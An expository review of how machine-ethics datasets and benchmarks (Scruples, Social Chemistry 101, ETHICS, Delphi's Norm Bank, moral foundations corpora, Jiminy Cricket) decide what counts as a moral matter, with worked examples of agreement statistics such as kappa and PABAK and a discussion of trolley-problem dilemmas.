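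A second part of Scruples, called Dilemmas, gives workers even less room to avoid a judgment. Lourie and colleagues extracted short descriptions of actions from the anecdotes, paired them at random and had five paid workers say which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, someone asks a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library, and someone else puts parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers said the library request was less ethical. This design suits ranking wrongs by seriousness, but workers could not answer that neither act was unethical, or that the parsley was a question of taste. Despite the name, the pairs are not moral dilemmas, because nobody in them has to choose between the two actions.

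In Social Chemistry 101, workers recorded the judgment in each rule on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The middle point is "expected/OK", with wearing clothes and arriving at work on time as examples, so it covers both things society requires and things it merely tolerates.

### Four categories with unclear edges

Forbes and colleagues did try to separate ethics from everything else. For each rule, a worker chose from four categories.

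| Category | What it covers | Example given to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Morality/ethics | Principles of right or wrong conduct | "It's wrong to turn your back on your friends who need your help." |
| Social norms | Standards of appropriate behaviour, especially conventions | "It's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost." |
| Advice | Prudent behaviour that improves one's own life | "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes." |
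| It is what it is | How things are, with no ethics or norms involved | "It is nice to be tall." |

Forbes and colleagues were mainly interested in the first two categories and wanted to be able to separate them from the others. But the categories overlap by design. Workers could choose any number of the four categories, including none, though they were encouraged to pick the best one or two. The researchers admit that "the lines are not always clear". They used every rule in their own experiments, regardless of category, and suggested that later users might want to filter the rules.

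This dataset includes the rule "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". One worker might tick social norms because of the word "rude". Another might think of the neighbour's lost sleep and tick morality, and a third might tick both. The definitions don't settle the choice, because many people also see conventions of appropriate behaviour as principles of right conduct. Turiel's interviewers at least asked whether an act would still be wrong without a rule against it. These workers had only a one-line definition and one example for each category, and only the moral example began with "It's wrong".

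The boundary between ethics and advice is also hard to draw. Among the rules that workers wrote about smoking, one is that cigarettes are bad for your health, which looks like advice, and another is that it's wrong to expose other people to second-hand smoke, which looks like ethics. A third, "It's bad to smoke", could be either. Similarly, in the medicine example, taking a prescribed tablet is prudent for the person who takes it, so it fits the advice category. But a builder who filtered out everything marked as advice might also lose rules relevant to Ana and David's disagreement about the missed tablet.

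Forbes and colleagues used 137 workers, who wrote an average of more than 2,000 rules each. Of these workers, 89 per cent were white and 7 per cent Black, 55 per cent were women, 44 per cent had a bachelor's degree and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the United States. All had passed a paid test on the guidelines, and the researchers checked their early work by hand. Careful training should produce better-formed rules, but it also teaches workers the researchers' idea of what a social rule looks like. The researchers had 50 workers label the same 400 rules, so their agreement can be measured.

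### What an agreement filter removes

Many builders ask several annotators about each item and discard the ones on which they disagree. Suppose five annotators say whether an item is an ethical matter, and the builder keeps it only if all five give the same answer. If each annotator independently says yes with probability p, the chance of five yeses is p^5 and the chance of five noes is (1 − p)^5. The item therefore survives with probability

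p^5 + (1 − p)^5.

The table compares this filter with a looser one that requires any four of the five to agree.

| Chance that an annotator calls the item ethical | Survives if all five must agree | Survives if four must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 98% |
| 70% | 17% | 56% |
| 50% | 6% | 38% |

A hypothetical pool contains 1,000 items. For each of 400 items, 95 per cent of people would say it was an ethical matter. For another 300, 70 per cent would say so, and for the last 300, half would. The unanimity filter keeps about 310 of the first group, 51 of the second and 19 of the third. The evenly split items fall from 30 per cent of the pool to 5 per cent of the dataset. Annotators agreed unanimously on every remaining item, including the 19 evenly split ones that passed by chance, about half of which are labelled "ethical" and half "not ethical". Someone who saw only the finished dataset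 would conclude that people hardly ever disagree about what counts as ethical.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the four-out-of-five rule for justice, deontology and the short commonsense items. For virtue ethics, all three annotators had to agree on a character trait. For the longer commonsense items, they used Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement. If 100 people voted independently on a post and each had a 90 per cent chance of taking the majority side, the post would pass about 6 per cent of the time. Reddit votes are not independent, however, because members see and upvote each other's comments. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed highly political and highly sexual posts. People often disagree about whether acts in these areas are moral matters, as the interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia showed.

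Annotators for the commonsense items were asked whether an act was wrong, but not whether it was an ethical matter. The agreement filter still tends to remove decisions whose ethical significance is disputed, while keeping some that have none. For example, people who think running a blender at 5am wrongs the neighbour will answer "wrong", but those who don't consider it an ethical matter can only answer "not wrong", so the item is likely to be removed. Taking a passport on a plane stays in the dataset because people who consider it morally permissible and people who consider it irrelevant to morality give the same answer.

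Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, and their documentation warns against using ETHICS for dilemmas or for cases on which people disagree significantly. They also released about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the votes had split roughly evenly, to test whether a model could tell contested cases from clear ones. The models of the time barely beat chance. When ten annotators from India relabelled each short commonsense item in the test set, their majority answer matched the original in 93.9 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that two groups of English speakers largely agree on the items kept in the dataset, but Hendrycks and colleagues had already removed the items most likely to divide them.

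Scruples keeps anecdotes that divide readers instead of discarding them. It records the label distribution, the full spread of votes on each story, along with a single label for the most popular answer. For the Dilemmas, however, Lourie and colleagues screened the paid workers with a program that scores reliability by how well a worker's answers agree with everyone else's. This catches people who click at random, but it could also exclude a careful person with an unusual moral outlook.

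### Delphi and the meaning of "it's okay"

The Norm Bank, the dataset used to train Delphi, combines judgments from several earlier datasets. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the work, lists about 1.5 million judgments from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from a set of short moral stories, 28,000 from a dataset on social bias and 21,000 from the commonsense part of ETHICS. The first version also included the Scruples Dilemmas. The researchers used templates to turn the judgments into questions and answers, and trained Delphi to give either a yes-or-no answer or a short phrase such as "it's rude".

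Delphi's answers put ethics, manners and safety on a single scale. Its output is "it's okay" for throwing a ball, "it's dangerous" for throwing a metal ball and "it's rude" for throwing a meatball. Mowing the lawn during the day is "expected", while mowing it late at night is "rude", unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi also outputs "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, although that act needs a strong reason to outweigh a serious objection and throwing a ball raises no objection. None of these outputs marks an act as outside ethics, so a morally neutral act gets the same answer as a justified killing.

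Delphi also judges things that people don't decide to do. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi returned "It's okay" for "being adopted". The answer is favorable, but it implies that being adopted might not have been okay.

Delphi opened to the public on a website in October 2021 and eventually received more than four million queries. As Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts, visitors soon drew racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal judgments from it. The site added a disclaimer within days, and then terms that users had to accept. Most of the public criticism concerned these judgments, but academic critics also questioned the data and the task.

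In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) critique all attempts to predict moral judgments from text, using Delphi as their main example. They argue that Delphi could learn morality from examples only if the examples represented every kind of situation that requires or allows a moral judgment. The inclusion problem therefore applies to training data too, and they do not see how anyone could work out what a representative sample should look like, let alone show that the Norm Bank is one.

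Talat and colleagues object that many of Delphi's judgments aren't moral. Its output was "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are pregnant or a Mormon, and "indefensible" for cleaning a toilet with a national flag. They classify these as questions of health, religion and politics. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals or what the rules require, and they count only the last as ethical.

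The soy milk example is convincing unless one believes in duties to oneself. The others are less clear than Talat and colleagues suggest. Drinking coffee during pregnancy may affect the future child, which makes it an ethical matter by the criterion of others' interests. Many participants in Berniūnas's studies considered the flag a moral matter. Talat and colleagues object to the Norm Bank's boundary between ethical and other matters, but many people would also dispute the boundary they draw themselves.

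Talat and colleagues also object to what Delphi does with the judgments. Jiang and colleagues had presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right or wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that outputting "it's wrong" about a new case is prescriptive, whatever the system's makers intend. An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), argues that such a model at best mimics the population that supplied its data. Averaging people's judgments does not bring the model closer to the truth either. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. A majority's moral view can't be checked this way, and in parts of Europe the majority is prejudiced against Roma people.

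In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend the project on several of these points. They describe the Norm Bank as a record of judgments by particular people, mainly educated white Americans, and say they do not necessarily endorse those judgments. They accept that a crowd's shared prejudices need correcting and, following the philosopher John Rawls, they want general principles of justice to constrain the patterns found in people's judgments. But they still think it is better to start from many people's views of simple cases, because researchers who start from principles have to rely more on their own values.

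Delphi's creators say they took an "inclusive approach" because recent work in moral psychology has found no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. This is the sceptical position of Stich and others, and it is a reasonable defence of including the flag. It is a much weaker defence of including the soy milk, because someone can doubt that the moral differs from the conventional and still think that a foolish act differs from a wrong one. A builder who includes everything can still label the kind of judgment each item contains, as Forbes and colleagues had tried to do, but Delphi's answers have no such labels.

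The mixture of ethics, etiquette and prudence also makes Delphi's results hard to interpret. Its answers matched the annotators' labels on 92.8 per cent of Norm Bank items that it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which had no special training on the data. Both scores measure how well a model predicts the annotators' answers across all three categories, so neither shows how well it does on the decisions that a particular user would consider ethical.

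### Asking laypeople to apply a theory

Clausen and colleagues criticise ETHICS most sharply. Four of its five parts are meant to represent theories or principles from moral philosophy, yet Hendrycks and colleagues had anonymous crowd workers turn these into test items. Clausen and colleagues reprint some of the items in their survey and argue that they look more like common sense, personal preference and etiquette than moral judgment. In one deontology item, a model has to recognise that a job applicant has no duty to learn the names and ages of the interviewer's children. In a utilitarianism item, it has to compare the view from a roof on a clear day with the view on a cloudy day.

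The roof item tests knowledge that a utilitarian would use in making an ethical decision, but it contains no decision, since nobody in it chooses the weather. Utilitarians hold that well-being is all that matters in itself, so a machine that applied their theory would need to know what people find pleasant, and Hendrycks and colleagues designed this part of the benchmark to test that. A high score on such items would show that a model can predict what people enjoy, but not that it can apply utilitarianism.

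The problem extends beyond ETHICS. Of the 45 datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed, nine name an ethical theory without giving a minimal definition, and eight more give no theoretical basis. They also say that the "vast majority" can be traced back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social Chemistry 101. This slightly overstates the pattern, since their table lists 18 of the 45 as independent, but the other 27 are connected to one another, mostly through those three. Anyone who builds a dataset from old items inherits the earlier choices about sources, instructions and filters, often without any record of what the filters removed.

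Reusing a dataset in another language can also change its items. MMLU's moral questions ask which of two scenarios, if either, is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. Clausen and colleagues compared the French and German translations of one scenario. The narrator turns up the radio to match the neighbour's noise in the French version, but to keep the neighbour awake in the German one. The German translation adds an intention to harm, which could turn a petty annoyance into a clear wrong.

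Clausen and colleagues advise builders to stop relying on crowd workers to put theories into practice, and to have computer scientists work with researchers from other disciplines instead. For a test that claims to represent deontology or utilitarianism, this is surely right, because laypeople have no particular reason to know what those theories imply. But the change would not produce a neutral list of items. Researchers have made opposite decisions about etiquette without any input from crowd workers. Clausen and colleagues exclude it from their survey because impolite behaviour is not the same as immoral behaviour, while Jiang and colleagues, whose team included a philosopher, decided to keep the two together.

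## How far annotators agree that something is a moral matter

In a few projects, annotators have judged whether something is a moral matter at all, or answered a similar question. Their answers suggest that people often disagree about what counts as a moral matter, but how much they appear to disagree depends on which statistic researchers use.

### Kappa and PABAK

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. This share can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who label almost everything non-moral will agree on most items, even if they never label the same item moral.

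Suppose annotators A and B each read 100 short texts and mark the ones that raise a moral matter.

| | B marks it as moral | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A marks it as moral | 5 | 5 |
| A does not | 5 | 85 |

They give the same answer for 90 texts, so their raw agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Cohen's kappa compares this with p_e, the agreement they would reach by chance. Each annotator marks 10 per cent of the texts. If they had picked them at random, they would both mark a given text with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is the agreement they achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve:

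κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. If A and B had both marked 45 texts, both left 45 unmarked and split on the other ten as before, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80. Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, removes this effect by treating the labels as equally common, which sets chance agreement between two labels at one half:

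PABAK = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1 = 0.80.

One researcher could therefore correctly calculate an agreement of 0.80 for the original table and conclude that people largely agree about what is moral, while another could correctly calculate 0.44 and conclude that they don't.

Kappa is usually the better guide for choosing test items, because agreement on texts that are obviously not moral raises PABAK so much. If A and B had each picked ten texts at random, their expected kappa would be zero, but their expected PABAK would be 0.64. It also helps to look only at the texts that at least one annotator marked. A and B both marked five of the 15 such texts in the table, so they would disagree on two-thirds of the candidates for an ethics benchmark.

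### Three collections of social media posts

Researchers who study moral language have built large collections of posts from Twitter, Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. Annotators label each post with the domains, or foundations, of Haidt's Moral Foundations Theory. They can also mark a post as non-moral, an option few ethics datasets offer.

The annotators judge whether a writer expresses a moral concern, which is not quite the same as judging whether a decision is ethically significant. In one tweet, a customer refuses to pay a phone company and accuses it of fraud. The tweet counts as moral because of how the customer talks about the bill, even if an onlooker would call it an ordinary billing dispute.

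The Twitter corpus, from 2020, has 35,108 tweets on seven topics, most with labels from three or four annotators. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, count 23 annotators and report low to moderate agreement on every moral foundation. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same zero point and maximum as kappa but also works when annotators labelled different items. Agreement was lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

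Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, had at least three annotators label each of 16,123 comments from twelve Reddit forums. They report mostly low values of kappa, in a version for more than two annotators, and medium to high values of PABAK. They put more weight on PABAK because moral comments are rare, but that rarity can also make PABAK overstate agreement. A majority of annotators chose "purity" for only 323 comments, or 2 per cent. Two people who each applied that label to a random 2 per cent of comments would have an expected PABAK of 0.92.

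The Reddit annotators were also unusually likely to agree. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduate research assistants for two months, telling them to be consistent but not to ignore their own beliefs just to match each other. They then chose five to label the rest of the corpus, partly because those five had agreed well with the others. Choosing annotators this way tends to remove people who would have disputed the items, so it has a similar effect to removing disputed items, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ETHICS.

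The annotators, by majority vote, labelled 63 per cent of the Reddit comments non-moral, even though the researchers had chosen about half of the sample for its moral-sounding vocabulary. The share was 86 per cent in a forum about nostalgia and 34 per cent in "Am I the Asshole?", a forum devoted to moral verdicts and the source of the Scruples anecdotes. The share in that forum may be as high as it is because the annotators read each comment without the post it answered, so a reply such as "I'd have done the same" could look non-moral whatever it was about.

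For *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had three trained undergraduates label 25,671 posts. The table shows their agreement figures and the share of posts on each topic that the majority called non-moral, calculated from the label counts.

| Topic | Kappa | PABAK | Non-moral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 0.92 | 0.90 | 42% |
| Volunteers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% |
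| Hangzhou Asian Games | 0.69 | 0.74 | 18% |
| Real estate | 0.61 | 0.75 | 59% |
| China–US summit | 0.56 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Volunteer army | 0.49 | 0.73 | 63% |
| People's livelihood | 0.45 | 0.50 | 70% |

Cao and colleagues suggest that kappa is high where a topic is explicitly moral. This explanation fits the topic of protecting animals, but not the difference between volunteers and the volunteer army, which have kappas of 0.87 and 0.49 despite having almost the same share of non-moral posts.

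The Weibo figures cover all the labels together. If one annotator labels a post "care" and another labels it "purity", they count as disagreeing, although both think the post is moral. Raw agreement on whether a post is moral at all must therefore be at least as high, though kappa could be higher or lower. The annotators also discussed the posts they disagreed on until they agreed on an answer, which would inflate the figures if the researchers calculated them afterwards.

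### When a foundation is absent

Most agreement figures for these corpora cover one moral foundation at a time. Annotators who disagree about whether a post expresses purity may still agree that it concerns morality, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how far annotators agree on what counts as a moral matter.

In the Reddit corpus, annotators could label a comment as moral without assigning it a moral foundation. The coding guide has a category called thin morality for judgments that something is good or bad without any sign of why, such as "John is a good man." By majority vote, annotators placed 2,414 comments, or 15 per cent of the corpus, in this category. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, used the corpus to train a program that detects foundations, and they coded thin morality as the absence of all of them. That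 was sensible for their purpose, but someone who later took "no foundation present" to mean "not moral" would discard many comments that annotators had called moral.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a moral foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it, whereas Trager and colleagues required at least half. The two rules give very different results for the same forums.

| Foundation | At least one annotator marked it | At least half marked it |
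|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.5% | 12.6% |
| Authority | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Loyalty | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| Purity | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The comparison is approximate because the released file that Nguyen and colleagues used has about 1,800 more comments. Still, for roughly four in five of the comments in which at least one annotator saw a concern with purity, most annotators did not. Even for care, the figure is about half. A builder who used the corpus to find test items about purity would get about five times as many by accepting comments that at least one annotator marked as by requiring a majority.

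The more direct calculation would reduce each annotator's labels to "moral" or "non-moral" and then compare annotators. The Twitter corpus has the data needed for this, since it lists every annotator's labels for each tweet.

### Annotators who see morality less often

Ren and colleagues investigated whether disagreement in the Twitter corpus came from stable differences between annotators. For each foundation, they trained a model to predict whether a particular annotator would label a tweet as expressing the virtue, the vice or neither, which they call "absent". They started with BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text.

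Their baseline predicts the same label for every annotator. A second version adds three numbers per annotator, which raise or lower the predicted probability that the person will choose "virtue", "vice" or "absent", regardless of the tweet's content. A third version gives each annotator a separate set of weights, so it can also learn that someone responds differently to particular kinds of tweet.

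The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. A label's F1 is high only if the model finds most of the cases with that label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Across the five foundations, macro F1 was 62.6 for the baseline, 66.8 with three numbers per annotator and 72.8 with separate weights. About two-fifths of the improvement comes from annotators' general leanings, such as a readiness to answer "absent". The rest seems to come from how individual annotators react to a tweet's content.

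Ren and colleagues looked more closely at four annotators who had read similar tweets. Annotators 7 and 8 leaned towards "absent" for both care and fairness. Annotators 5 and 6 had similar leanings for care, but for fairness 5 leaned towards "absent" and 6 leaned away from it. So some people seem to see less moral content in general, while others see less of a particular kind. However, "absent" also covers tweets in which the annotator saw a different foundation, so these results don't quite show that annotators 7 and 8 called more tweets non-moral.

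The third model was much worse than the baseline at predicting the aggregated label, the single answer that a dataset usually keeps for each tweet. To get the model's answer, the researchers averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, including many who had never labelled anything on the tweet's topic. They warn that a model can score well on aggregated labels even when the annotators differ greatly.

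Trager and colleagues also tried to predict individual annotators' labels for Reddit text, mostly by showing large language models examples of each person's labeling. The gains were modest, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. They had already chosen annotators who tended to agree, so there were probably fewer differences for a model to learn.

### Text games, where every action is a candidate

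Annotators see posts that somebody has already chosen for the collection. In a text adventure game, the player types commands such as "open the window", and the program describes what happens. The program's code contains all the possible actions, so annotators can, in principle, consider every one and decide which are ethically significant.

For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), some of whom had worked on ETHICS, recruited graduate and undergraduate computer science students to annotate 25 commercial games, most of them from the 1980s. The students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked the lines that corresponded to "morally salient" scenarios, meaning those with ethical significance. The resulting benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, measures how often a program acts immorally while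 trying to win.

The Jiminy Cricket benchmark has an unusually explicit inclusion rule. A scenario counts if it is morally salient under at least one of five traditions: jurisprudence, deontology, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism. Requiring only one tradition, rather than agreement among all reasonable criteria, makes the moral domain very broad. Annotators labelled each scenario as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from one to three. Murder is bad for others at level three, and killing a small plant is bad for others at level one. Drinking water and brushing one's teeth are both good for oneself at level one, although most people would call them prudent at best.

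To check the labels, two annotators independently categorised 42 scenarios from three of the games. They agreed every time on whether a scenario was good or bad and for whom, and 95 per cent of the time when severity was included. This shows that the categories are easy to apply with a detailed list of examples. But somebody had already picked out the scenarios. To measure agreement on moral significance, two people would have had to read the same unmarked code and compare the lines they chose.

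In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took 210 moments from the games where the original annotators had labelled an action, and showed each one to five crowd workers along with the 15 turns before it. The workers, 71 in all, first said whether the player's actions were morally salient. If so, they then said whether the actions were good or bad, for whom and how severely.

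The workers considered 81 per cent of the situations morally salient. They agreed with the original annotators on whether a situation was good or bad in 67 per cent of cases, on whether it was good or bad and for whom in 50 per cent, and on all three details in 24 per cent. Two workers who saw the same situation agreed on whether it was morally salient 73 per cent of the time.

That last figure is among the most direct measurements of disagreement about significance, but much of the agreement it records could be due to chance. If 81 per cent of individual answers were "salient", two workers answering at random in that proportion would agree 69 per cent of the time (0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69), and kappa would be only about 0.12. However, the 81 per cent refers to situations, and the share of individual answers may have been lower. If that share was 70 per cent, kappa would be about 0.36. Neither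 kappa value suggests that the workers had a firm shared idea of which actions were moral matters. PABAK would be 0.46 in both cases.

The 81 per cent is also hard to interpret. The original labels ignored context, so breaking into a house was always labelled bad, whereas the workers knew what had led up to it. They may have rejected some situations because the story made the action innocent. On the other hand, the survey asked about "the actions taken in this game", and each excerpt contained 16 turns, so a worker could have answered "salient" because of a theft ten turns earlier, even if the labelled action seemed trivial.

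Every excerpt in the study contained a labelled action, so the workers could reject a label but could not point out an action that the original annotators had missed. The check on 42 scenarios could not reveal missed actions either. This matters because labelled actions are a small part of a game. For example, if annotators labelled 50 of a game's 1,000 possible actions and the public confirmed 81 per cent of the labels, that would be about 40 actions. If the public also thought that 5 per cent of the other 950 were moral matters, that would add 47 or 48 more. The labels would then cover less than half of the actions that the public considered moral matters.

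Hiring people to check every unlabelled action would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough to estimate how many the annotators had missed. Language models now make it practical to label everything. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark built on 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, uses them to label its scenes for harms such as deception, and its paper reports that they did this better than human annotators. This is useful evidence about accuracy, but accuracy is measured against labels already treated as correct. The result cannot show whether people agree on which scenes raise an ethical matter, or whether the list of harms covers everything they would include.

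### Four hundred rules with fifty labels each

Of the crowd-sourced datasets, Social Chemistry 101 comes closest to recording whether annotators consider something a moral matter, because morality is one of its categories for rules. Most rules were labelled by only one worker each, so agreement on whether they are moral cannot be measured. The exception is a set of 400 rules that were each labelled by 50 people, with 100 rules from each of the dataset's four sources.

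Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used these 400 rules to compare language models with people. They studied a different label, the worker's guess at how many people would agree with the rule, on a five-step scale from almost nobody to almost everybody. Agreement among the 100 workers was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.032).

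This figure may understate how far the workers agreed, because alpha has the same difficulty with common labels as kappa. If most people accept most of the rules, nearly all the answers will be near the top of the scale, and alpha can be close to zero even when the workers' guesses are similar. The figure does show that the workers had little shared sense of which rules were more widely accepted.

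Forbes and colleagues mention that some judgments also varied with the workers' characteristics. Galarnyk and colleagues obtained the workers' demographic details and found that the eleven models they tested, which are now old, mostly gave answers closest to those of workers under 40, often with higher incomes. This implies that the groups' typical answers must have differed on at least some rules. All the workers lived in the United States, so differences between countries can't explain the variation.

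It is unclear whether anyone has published how far the 50 workers agreed on the morality category. This would be one of the most useful figures on the subject, because 50 workers are enough to distinguish a rule that nearly everyone calls moral from one that divides people evenly. With three annotators, as in most of the social media corpora, a two-to-one split could easily be chance.

### Why annotators disagree

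Some of the disagreement must come from careless work. Ammanabrolu and colleagues paid annotators an average of eight dollars an hour to read long game transcripts, and anyone doing that will sometimes click the wrong box. But random slips should be hard to predict, and Ren and colleagues predicted individual annotators' labels much better once their model could account for differences between annotators. A lazy habit would be predictable, though. Someone who picked "absent" whenever a tweet took too long to understand would look much like annotators 7 and 8. Giving annotators some of the same items again a few weeks later would reveal random slips but not habits like this one.

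Vague text probably explains more of the disagreement. The tweets in the Twitter corpus average about 19 words and punctuation marks, and annotators often had to guess what the writer meant. In the Weibo corpus, the same three people had a kappa of 0.92 on posts about protecting animals and 0.45 on posts about people's livelihood. They were presumably as careful with one topic as the other, and their moral outlooks were the same, so either the livelihood posts were less clear or that topic brought out differences between the annotators that animals did not.

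Some messages are clearly moral even though it is unclear which moral foundation they express. The Reddit coding guide discusses a message calling everything to do with abortion these days "reprehensible". A reader can't tell whether the writer is worried about women's rights or the sanctity of life, so annotators may well choose different foundations, but they would all consider the message moral. This is another reason agreement on individual foundations can understate agreement on what is moral.

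Instructions also affect whether annotators label something as moral. In the Twitter corpus, a shared CNN headline about crowds protesting the death of Freddie Gray, with the slogan "No justice, no peace", was labeled "non-moral". Trager and colleagues' later guide uses the same tweet as an example of proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. The guide also tells annotators to assume that people endorse the messages they share. The label changed even though neither the tweet's wording nor anyone's moral views had. Similarly, a worker who had just read in the Jiminy Cricket instructions that drinking water is a minor good would probably call more actions morally salient than one who had not.

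Ren and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that annotators have different moral outlooks. They point out that treating annotators as individuals helped most for authority, loyalty and purity, which fewer people endorse than care and fairness. For authority and purity, the gains in F1 on the virtue and vice labels averaged nearly 20 points, but the gain for loyalty was 11.4 points, hardly more than the 10.4 for care. Authority, loyalty and purity are also the three rarest foundations in the corpus and may be harder to recognise in a tweet. The pattern could therefore reflect differences in outlook or in how well annotators understood the harder categories.

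To decide between these explanations, researchers would need separate information about the annotators' moral views. Ren and colleagues had none. Trager and colleagues gave their annotators a questionnaire about moral values, but their five main annotators were all undergraduates at one private university, which is far too small and too narrow a group. Ammanabrolu and colleagues recorded the politics of their 71 workers, of whom about 47 were liberal and 19 conservative, which would allow a rough comparison of how often each group called an action morally salient.

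The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia are better evidence of real differences in outlook than any of these annotation projects, because everyone interviewed heard complete stories and vague text was much less of a problem. If annotators differ as much as the interviewees did, better training and clearer instructions will remove only part of their disagreement about what is a moral matter.

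## Dilemmas from philosophy as test items

Philosophers usually write dilemmas to test theories. They describe two cases that differ in one factor and ask whether the verdict differs too. If it does, and a theory implies that the factor makes no difference, then either the theory or people's intuitions are wrong. Researchers who give the same dilemma to a machine have a different purpose, which the dilemma does not always suit.

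### What the trolley cases isolate

Philippa Foot introduced the best-known example in a 1967 paper on abortion. Keeling retells it alongside several later cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a companion case, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth for the organs. Each choice is between one death and five, so anyone who thinks only the amount of harm matters should approve of both killings. Most people approve of steering the trolley but not of killing the sixth patient.

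Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody either way and should kill as few people as possible. A surgeon who does nothing only lets five people die, and she thought the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's cases challenge this explanation. Suppose that a bystander, not the driver, can pull a switch to divert the trolley. She must either let five people die or kill one. By Foot's account she is in the surgeon's position, yet most people think she may pull the switch. Now suppose that George is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man in front of it. Most people think he may not push the man, although he too would be killing one person instead of letting five die. Frances Kamm suggests that the difference lies in how the one person's death relates to the rescue. Turning the trolley saves the five, and the death on the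 side track does nothing to help them, whereas George needs the man's body to stop the trolley.

These philosophers used trolley cases to study other moral questions. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), trolleys suited Foot's purpose because people have fewer settled opinions about them than about abortion.

The case of Hal, who needs Carla's insulin, works the same way. Its details rule out simpler explanations of people's verdicts, such as that Hal was careless or that Carla had agreed to lend him a dose. A philosopher can then change one detail at a time. If Carla has only one dose left and needs it tonight, the conflict is between two lives, and property hardly matters. If Hal leaves enough money to replace what he takes, anyone who still objects must care about something other than Carla's financial loss.

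In a case like this, the test-taker also doesn't need to notice that the decision is ethically significant. People can still disagree about which features the case should have listed. It might matter whether Carla would have agreed if Hal had reached her, or whether he had time to call an ambulance. Keeling reports that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object to trolley cases about cars partly because the cases leave out who caused the collision and whether a manufacturer has a special duty to protect its passengers. Someone who thinks responsibility is decisive has no reason to accept either answer to a case that omits it.

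### How professional philosophers answer

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, philosophers answered questions about what one ought to do in the switch and footbridge cases. The percentages below come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results* and include people who only leaned towards an answer. About 1,740 people answered each question, and a few chose more than one option.

| Case | Act, killing one to save five | Don't act | Other answers |
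|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch | 63% | 13% | 25% |
| Push the man off the footbridge | 22% | 56% | 23% |

Of the philosophers, 63 per cent favoured pulling the switch and 22 per cent favoured the push, so at least two-fifths must have favoured the switch but not the push. Those philosophers must think that something besides the number of deaths matters.

PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* breaks down the other answers to the switch case. About 8 per cent of respondents were undecided, 6 per cent thought there was no fact of the matter, and 5 per cent found the question too unclear to answer. Sixty-three people wrote that they held some alternative view, and the word they used most often was "permissible". The question was what one *ought* to do, so it had no option for people who thought either choice was allowed.

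If a benchmark builder took the philosophers' majority answers as ground truth, a machine would lose a mark for refusing to pull the switch, a choice that about one philosopher in eight agrees with, or for pushing the man, which more than one in five agree with.

### GenEth and the ethicist's list of features

Anderson and Anderson (2014), a computer scientist and a philosopher, built GenEth, a program that derives a general principle from particular cases. They wanted ethicists to supply the answers and thought that ethicists agree more often than people assume. For each case, an ethicist compares two actions, lists the ethically relevant features, gives each action a whole-number score on each feature and says which action is better. The program uses only the scores and the verdict.

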